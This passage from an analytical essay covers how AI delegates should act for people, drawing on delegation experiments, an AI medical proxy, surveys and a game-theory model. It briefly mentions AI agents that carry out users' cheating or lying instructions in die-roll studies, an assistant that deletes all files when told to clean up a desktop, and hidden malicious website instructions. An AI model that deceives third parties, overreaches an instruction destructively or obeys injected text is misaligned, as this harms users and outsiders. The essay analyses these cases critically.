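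The results from bargaining and dictator games don't necessarily conflict. Treiman and colleagues compared people who trained a machine with people who did not, while Klockmann and colleagues compared different consequences of training. The games also involve different choices. A responder who rejects $2 gives up little to punish someone who has treated her badly, whereas a dictator who shares gives up her own money for someone who has done nothing for her.

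Choices made for a machine aren't necessarily a distorted version of the real ones. If Anna rejects $2 because she wants machines to make fair offers, her choice is more like an instruction than a sample of her ordinary behaviour. It may be a good guide to how she wants machines to divide money, but a delegate that learned from it to reject every $2 offer on her behalf would turn down money she would normally take.

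Privacy rules increasingly require companies to disclose training and ask for consent, so telling people less about it would not be a simple solution. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) warn in *Opting In?* that people who agree may differ from those who refuse, so asking for consent can affect both who supplies the data and how they behave.

### Asking people or watching them choose

A system could also ask its user what she wants. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared asking people what they want with inferring it from their choices, using decisions about risk. Their 267 American participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their earlier choices while they wrote. The researchers gave each participant's choices to one copy of the language model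 Claude Opus 4.5 and the instructions to another. Each copy predicted what the participant would choose in 13 new pairs.

| What the model had | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| The participant's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that the model itself wrote from those choices | 73% |

The model made about 9.6 correct predictions out of 13 using a person's choices and 9.2 using their written instructions, a statistically reliable but small difference. Many of the correct predictions required no knowledge of the person, since some lotteries were clearly better than others. Compared with predictions made without either, the instructions raised accuracy by six percentage points and the choices raised it by nine.

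The model predicted as well from only two choices as it did from written instructions, provided that the choices came from the harder problems. Two choices from easy problems helped less, presumably because nearly everyone chooses the same way on those.

Participants seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. Claude's instructions worked about as well as the choices themselves, so the information can be put into words. Its instructions were more than six times as long as the participants' own and mentioned expected value much more often, while participants wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning. But Claude had to see a person's choices before it could describe them, so this approach still requires observing people. Instructions written by another model, GPT-5.4, predicted no better than the participants' own.

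Individual results varied widely around the averages. Choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants, instructions did for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. Choices had a larger advantage for people who often broke the standard theory of rational choice, as Savage did when he treated the same lottery tickets differently in two decisions. Each violation lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for instructions and 2.6 for choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences that are harder to describe.

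These participants may instead have written down a rule they believed in and then failed to follow it. In that case, a system that learned only from their choices would copy their mistakes, as it would have copied the choice Savage came to regret. The experiment can't show which interpretation is right, because it counts a prediction as correct only when it matches what the person does next. A statement that differs from her behaviour is therefore counted as wrong, even if it describes what she would want on reflection.

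People's statements are not a neutral standard either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people judge their own values. A system may get a different answer from Anna if it asks about fairness before money than if it asks about money first.

A person's written instructions and her choices led language models to conflicting predictions in about a quarter of cases. When given both, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang link this gap to differences in how the companies train their models. If they are right, someone who delegates to a model may never find out that her choice of product partly determined whether it followed her instructions or her choices.

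Letting people choose the method doesn't solve the problem. Ellis and Huang asked participants whether an agent should use their choices or their instructions. Among participants for whom one method worked better, 56% picked that method, which is not significantly different from guessing. Most participants chose a method they expected to work at least as well as the other, but they greatly overestimated the difference between the two and were often wrong about which worked better.

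### Expecting a machine to choose as we would

A principal may also let a machine decide because she wrongly expects it to share her tastes. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) asked 300 Americans to make choices about risk, delayed payments, giving and strategy. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose for a human user in the same situations, and earned a bonus for accuracy. The chatbot, GPT-4o, knew nothing about them.

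In a dictator game with 100 tokens, participants gave 27 on average and expected GPT-4o to give 32, but it gave 49. When the recipient got two tokens for each one given, participants gave 29 and expected GPT-4o to give 33, but it gave 64. In a risky bet, participants staked 32 of 100 tokens and expected GPT-4o to stake 36, but it staked 12. In all nine problems, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people did than to what GPT-4o did.

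Participants also expected the chatbot to resemble them personally. Those who gave 10 tokens more in the 100-token game predicted, on average, that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 tokens more. Participants' own giving also predicted their guesses about a dictator game they had not played, so they were not just repeating earlier answers. Participants with more experience of AI tools made this error to about the same degree.

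The researchers collected these data in January 2025, and newer models may divide money or take risks differently from GPT-4o. He and colleagues expect the second error to last longer. If people with different tastes each assume that the same machine chooses much as they would, most of them will be wrong no matter how it behaves.

Because of such errors, improving a machine can leave its users worse off. Suppose Anna's own quick guess is typically $10 away from the best choice. A machine is off by $22, but she notices only half of its error and thinks it is off by $11, so she decides for herself. Its developer then reduces the error to $18. She now believes it is off by $9 and lets the machine decide, so she ends up $18 away from the best choice instead of $10. He and colleagues derived this effect in a theoretical model and did not test it on participants.

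Choosing to delegate is therefore weak evidence that a principal wants what her delegate does. If a participant would give 27 tokens herself, and lets the chatbot decide because she expects it to give 32, she has not shown that she prefers the 49 it gives. The same caution applies to human agents, but participants in a follow-up experiment predicted other people's choices much more accurately than they had predicted GPT-4o's.

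### From lotteries to giving and lying

Ellis and Huang's comparison covered only lotteries in which participants' own money was at stake. Participants had no reason to present themselves as more cautious or daring than they were, and an inaccurate instruction could cost them money. When other people can lose out, a principal may want her instructions to sound better than her wishes. She might write "be fair" but be pleased when the agent shares very little. A system that relies on written instructions would also have to decide how seriously to take a hint. Human readers and principals judged this differently in the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues.

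There is also no single set of future choices for checking predictions about giving. With lotteries, Ellis and Huang could use the next 13 decisions, which participants made in much the same way as the first. With giving, the result would depend on whether the experimenter let people divide the money themselves. Going by the averages in Hamman and colleagues' experiment, a system that learned from direct gifts would predict about twice what recipients got if the test used agents, and one that learned from principals with agents would predict about half of what recipients got if the test used direct gifts. The experiments by He and colleagues included dictator games, but they measured what people expect of a machine, not how well a machine can learn what they want.

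The gap would be even wider for lying. In Köbis and colleagues' study, nearly everyone who reported their own die rolls was honest, but most of those who had to set a dial were not. A system that used people's own reports to predict how they would set the dial would therefore be wrong about most of them.

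## What an AI delegate should carry out

What Anna prefers, what she has authorised an AI delegate to do, and what the delegate may do to other people are separate questions. Even if a system could predict every choice she would make, both directly and through an agent, those predictions would not establish which choices she has allowed it to make for her, or whether she may make them at other people's expense.

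Anna might love to put her savings into a friend's restaurant, but if she has told her delegate to buy only index funds, it has no authority to invest in the restaurant. An instruction can also seem to allow something she doesn't want. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Anna may also want and ask for something she has no right to take, such as money obtained by lying to her employer.

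### Investing for Anna and for a child

Anna authorises her delegate to invest $10,000 of her savings for a year, and she alone bears the result. A deposit earns a sure $500. A fund is equally likely to gain $2,000 or lose $600, so it earns $700 on average. Her past choices imply that she would accept a sure $400 instead of the fund's uncertain return. The delegate should therefore choose the deposit, although the fund earns more on average.

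She also holds $10,000 that her brother left to his eight-year-old daughter, Lily. When Anna chooses for other people, she treats the same fund as worth a sure $600, so a delegate that copied those choices would put Lily's money in the fund. If it copied Anna's choices for herself, it would pick the deposit. Neither choice depends on anything about Lily, and neither does the finding by Batteux and colleagues that people take about as much risk for others as for themselves. Lily is the principal and Anna is her agent, so Anna can't authorise the delegate to take risks with Lily's money that Anna may not take herself.

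People who decide for someone else usually choose either what that person would have chosen (substituted judgement) or what is best for them (the best-interests standard). The delegate can use substituted judgement for Anna's savings because it knows a good deal about her choices and can ask her about the rest. It has to use the best-interests standard for Lily, because an eight-year-old has no settled attitude to investment risk. If Lily needs the money for university in ten years, she has time to recover from a bad year, and the fund may suit her. If the money has to pay her school fees next summer, losing $600 could hurt her more than gaining $2,000 would help.

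When the money is Anna's own, the delegate should follow her informed preference, not the best-interests standard. If she is cautious because she wrongly believes that the fund could lose everything, the delegate should explain the mistake and ask her again. But if she understands the odds and still prefers the deposit, the delegate should choose it, even if an adviser might think that someone who won't retire for 30 years should accept more risk. Buying the fund would impose someone else's idea of a good investor on her.

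### An AI proxy for medical decisions

Doctors and families have to choose between the same standards when a patient can't speak. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) notes that policy on such decisions emphasises the patient's wishes, but that the people who speak for patients misrepresent those wishes in about a third of cases. One participant said that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but that in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor something else. In Singapore, where the study took place, doctors deciding about resuscitation have to consider the patient's best interests, but they don't have to follow her advance care plan or the proxy she appointed.

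Sim and colleagues built a prototype AI proxy on GPT-4o and tried it with 15 people aged 40 and over. Participants first told it what mattered to them, such as independence or not being a burden, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable illness to the last weeks of life, and decided in each whether they would want CPR if their heart stopped. They saw the proxy's recommendation and its reasons only after deciding. The prompt for the next scenario included their answers and comments.

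Participants accepted 65 of the proxy's 75 recommendations (87%), but in nine of those cases the proxy had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen. It therefore matched people's own choices in only 56 cases (75%). Recommending the most common choice in each scenario to everyone would have matched almost as many, 53, without using any information about the individual, although nobody could have known the most common choices in advance.

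The nine changes of mind are hard to interpret. The proxy's reasons may have helped participants work out what they wanted, and one said the bot gave her words for what she was feeling. The reasons may also simply have persuaded them. An unconscious patient can't read an explanation and change her mind, so the 75% better indicates how well the proxy could stand in for her. But that figure comes from a small group of mostly well-educated people imagining illnesses. It also doesn't show that the proxy is more accurate than a relative, because no relatives made predictions for the same scenarios.

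The two standards could lead to different decisions for one widow in the study. She believed CPR was not very effective but chose it in most scenarios, because she wanted to spare her children guilt by letting them know that someone had tried. A doctor who considered only her medical interests might decide against CPR, but a proxy that followed her wishes would ask for it.

Substituted judgement becomes less reliable as the patient's instructions age. Participants expected their priorities to change as they got older and their children grew up, and some pointed out that new treatments could make a hopeless illness treatable. One said her confidence in the proxy would depend on how often, how thoroughly and how recently she had tested it. Several wanted a doctor, relative or other witness to stay involved even if they trusted the proxy. Anna's delegate has an easier task than a medical proxy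 because it can usually show her a decision before acting on it.

### Dividing a shared bonus

Anna and her colleague Ben finish a project, and their employer gives Anna $1,000 to divide between them. She asks her AI delegate to divide it. When she divided money herself in the past, she gave away 30%, but she also kept using an agent who gave away nothing.

| What the delegate does | What Ben gets | Main difficulty |
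| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the choices Anna made herself | $300 | She may have given the money only because she disliked refusing |
| Copies what her chosen agent did | Nothing | She may have accepted this only because the agent made the decision |
| Shows her a split and waits for approval | Whatever she approves | The proposal, or being asked at all, may affect her answer |

Hamman and colleagues suggested that researchers study approval by the principal as a remedy. If Anna has to approve a specific amount before anyone gets paid, she knows what the delegate will do and can't easily tell herself that the delegate made the decision.

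Anna's approval authorises the payment, but it doesn't prove that she wants to make it. Asking for approval can bring back social pressure. Dana and colleagues found that some people pay to avoid being asked for money, so Anna might approve $300 just to end an uncomfortable moment. People can still authorise a gift that they make partly out of discomfort, but the delegate should avoid adding to the pressure. "Are you sure you want to leave Ben with nothing?" pushes Anna towards sharing, and "Keep your full bonus?" pushes her towards keeping the money. It would be better to state both amounts plainly and not tell Ben that the delegate had asked her.

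People can also approve a proposal too easily. The proxy that Sim and colleagues tested recommended the opposite of the participant's own choice 19 times, and participants accepted nine of those recommendations. If Anna were as easily swayed, the amount the delegate proposes could affect how much Ben gets. She could avoid this by naming an amount before seeing any proposal, as participants did with their decisions about CPR, but then she would be dividing the bonus herself and the delegate would only make the transfer.

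Another objection is that if Anna hasn't answered, giving Ben $300 by default would spend her money on a guess. If the whole $1,000 is hers, giving him nothing may be safer, because she can still pay him next week, whereas asking him to return $300 would be awkward. But if the employer meant to reward both of them for their work, keeping everything would deprive Ben of money he had earned, and Anna couldn't authorise that. Recipients in dictator games usually have no such claim, so the average gift in those experiments is a poor guide to what Ben should get.

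If the employer did leave the split to Anna, the delegate could hold the money until she answers. But then she could keep it by never answering, much as some dictators in the experiment by Dana and colleagues let a computer choose for them. To avoid this, she could decide in advance what should happen if she misses a deadline, or approve a general rule, such as an equal split whenever a colleague did half the work. De Melo and colleagues found that people often acted more fairly when they set rules for a machine, so Anna's rule might be more generous than her case-by-case decisions, but she would have agreed to it and could change it.

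### What people say they would delegate

A survey can help show how much authority people want to give an AI delegate. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Each participant considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and the researchers scored the answers from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it). Participants wanted the system to do the whole task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. Average scores ranged from 1.51 for mental health to 2.40 for travel, with 2.07 for personal finance and 1.96 for work.

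People wanted the AI agent to do more if they trusted it more, and less if they worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling. This worry could also matter for gifts, since someone who enjoys rewarding a colleague may want to divide a bonus herself even if a delegate would choose the same amount.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which an AI system does much of the work while people keep control of important decisions. One participant wanted a system to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". But the evidence that people want to approve what the system does is weaker than this suggests. When participants described how the AI system should do the task, they asked for help or collaboration in 66% of usable answers and asked it to carry out the task in 48%, sometimes asking for both. They explicitly kept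 the right to review, approve or overrule what it did in only 8.8%. More people might have wanted this right without thinking to mention it. Participants who wanted no AI involvement in a task weren't asked this question, and they may care most about control.

The results support letting people set different limits for different tasks, but they don't show what a delegate should do with Anna's bonus. None of the 45 tasks involved lying, dividing money or investing on someone else's behalf. Participants said how much each task affected people they cared about, and this made no detectable difference to how much they wanted to automate once the researchers accounted for other factors. But a colleague who gets less money may not be someone the participant cares about. The tasks were hypothetical, and most participants already knew AI systems well and liked them, so other people might be less willing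 to delegate.

### Filing a false expense claim

After a work trip, Anna has $180 of real expenses. She tells her delegate to claim $240 by adding a taxi ride that she never took. She clearly wants the extra $60, and she has given a clear instruction, so there is no need to compare her choices in different settings. The case against obeying her depends on what she can give permission for:

1. Anna can permit a delegate to do only what she may do herself.
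2. She may not take her employer's money by deceiving it, unless it has agreed to be deceived.
3. Her employer has not agreed.
4. So she can't permit the delegate to make the false claim, however sincerely she wants the money.

The argument doesn't rule out every false statement. Anna could ask her delegate to mislead her about plans for her own birthday party, because she would be the one deceived and would have agreed to it.

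A delegate does more than a pen if it has to invent a plausible route, time and fare for the taxi. Some people might still call it a tool rather than an agent, one that can no more be expected to refuse a false number than a pen can, and say that Anna remains responsible for what she signs. But it may replace a person who would have refused, as about half of the human agents did when principals wanted full cheating in the die-roll experiment by Köbis and colleagues. If machines take over such work and always obey, employers will receive more false claims even if employees are no less honest than before.

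Loyalty gives a better reason to obey. An agent who constantly weighs her principal's interests against everyone else's serves her principal poorly, and people couldn't trust a delegate that worked partly for their employer. But loyalty doesn't require lying. A lawyer can argue one side of a case and keep her client's secrets without making up evidence. Likewise, Anna's delegate can look for every expense she is entitled to claim, including any she has forgotten, and doesn't have to tell her employer what she asked for. It should tell Anna it has left out the taxi, so she doesn't think it has claimed the full $240.

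Anna may also know things that the delegate doesn't. Perhaps she did take a taxi and lost the receipt, or her employer pays a fixed travel allowance whatever she spends. Claiming the allowance would not be deceptive, even if it exceeded her costs. A delegate that refused without asking could therefore fail her when she had done nothing wrong. If she had only written "get me back as much as possible", the delegate could reasonably take this to mean as much as the rules allow.

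Another objection is that people customarily bluff, but bluffing is easiest to defend when both sides know it is allowed and can protect themselves. A seller says $5,000 is her lowest price when she would take $4,500, and an experienced buyer doesn't believe her. If everyone in Anna's office pads their expenses, her false claim might seem like a similar bluff. Her employer might accept that employees round a $23.60 fare up to $24, but it is unlikely to have accepted invented taxi rides. If Anna would have to hide the custom from the people who pay the claims, they haven't agreed to it.

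Negotiation is a harder case because bluffing may actually be an accepted custom there. Anna's delegate could ask for $5,000 and decline to reveal her lowest price, which would protect her interests without lying. But she might do worse than a seller who bluffs, and a buyer who expects bluffing may not feel wronged by it. It is less clear whether people accept bluffing from software, since a buyer might expect a machine's statements about price to be literally true.

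### Rules that developers publish

AI companies also limit what users can authorise. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026), distinguishes root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models similarly combines "hard constraints" with behaviour that users and the businesses deploying the models can adjust, according to Ao and Wu's *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026). They report that Google lets developers change how strictly its Gemini models filter several kinds of content but always blocks certain core harms. The company xAI puts more emphasis on user control, within legal and safety limits.

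The way the delegate handles the bonus should be a default that Anna can change, so that she can tell it always to ask her first or to follow a rule she has approved. If she could also switch off the ban on false claims, it would not protect her employer when she wanted to lie. Her employer could safely have that power over its own expense software, because it would be the one losing money. A general assistant deals with many people who have no access to its settings, so they need rules that its user can't change.

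The Model Spec also discusses people outside the conversation as a danger to the user, since an assistant could end up "erroneously following malicious instructions hidden in a website". In the expense claim, the outsider is the one at risk, because the user wants the assistant to mislead them. A delegate therefore has to avoid taking orders from outsiders but still consider how its actions affect them.

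Users can learn from a published rule what the developer intends, but not how reliably the model follows it. General reminders about honesty often failed in the guardrail tests by Köbis and colleagues. OpenAI acknowledges that "not all risks from AI can be mitigated through model behavior alone". An employer who checks receipts can catch a false claim even if the delegate's rules fail to prevent it.

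### Whether people would keep choosing a moral delegate

People may not want a delegate that refuses to cheat if they can easily get one that obeys. Ao and Wu model how demand for constrained AI could change over time. In their model, people meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5.

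Selfish people care only about these payoffs, so they defect whenever they can. Conditional cooperators also get 3 extra units of satisfaction from mutual cooperation itself, so they prefer cooperating with a cooperator (worth 6 to them) to exploiting one (worth 5). But nobody can tell who is selfish. Without AI, conditional cooperators will risk cooperating only if they make up at least half of the population.

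Everyone then chooses an AI agent. A moral AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can do either, and each player can see which kind the other has chosen. A conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI cooperates when she meets a moral AI, because she knows that it won't defect. A selfish person takes advantage of it. Suppose a third of the population are conditional cooperators. In the model's equilibrium, 60% of them choose the moral AI, which gives the following results:

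| Group | Share of the population | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional cooperators with a moral AI | 20% | 1.0 |
| Conditional cooperators with an unconstrained AI | 13% | 1.4 |
| Selfish people, all with an unconstrained AI | 67% | 1.8 |

Without AI, everyone would defect and get a payoff of 1. The moral AI makes some cooperation possible, but selfish people gain most from it. Ao and Wu assume that preferences become more common when the people who hold them earn more, so conditional cooperators gradually become rarer. Once they are down to a fifth of the population, only 20% of them still choose the moral AI. At a sixth, nobody chooses it, and everyone defects again.

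The decline in conditional cooperators stops sooner if players can't always see which AI the other person uses, because the moral AI is then less useful and people give it up earlier. But if the moral AI has a small chance of letting its user defect, it becomes more attractive, so people keep using it for longer and conditional cooperators become even rarer.

Ao and Wu's model shows that a constrained delegate can lose its users even if it makes cooperation possible, when other people remain free to exploit it. These results are not a forecast, since Ao and Wu have no data on real users. The model leaves out reputation and repeated dealings, which might make cooperation worthwhile, and treats people as either selfish or conditionally cooperative. Users in the model can always choose an unconstrained AI, so it doesn't show what would happen if the law or all the major developers imposed the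 same limits on everyone.

The outcome can change if people are allowed to refuse to deal with each other. Ao and Wu find an equilibrium in which everyone chooses the moral AI and turns away anyone who doesn't. Selfish people choose it too, because otherwise nobody would deal with them, and everyone gets 3. Conditional cooperators then do as well as selfish people, although selfish people still do better in other equilibria of the model. Anna's employer could try something similar by accepting expense claims only from software that checks each item against a payment record. Even employees who would like to invent a taxi ride would then have a reason to use that software.
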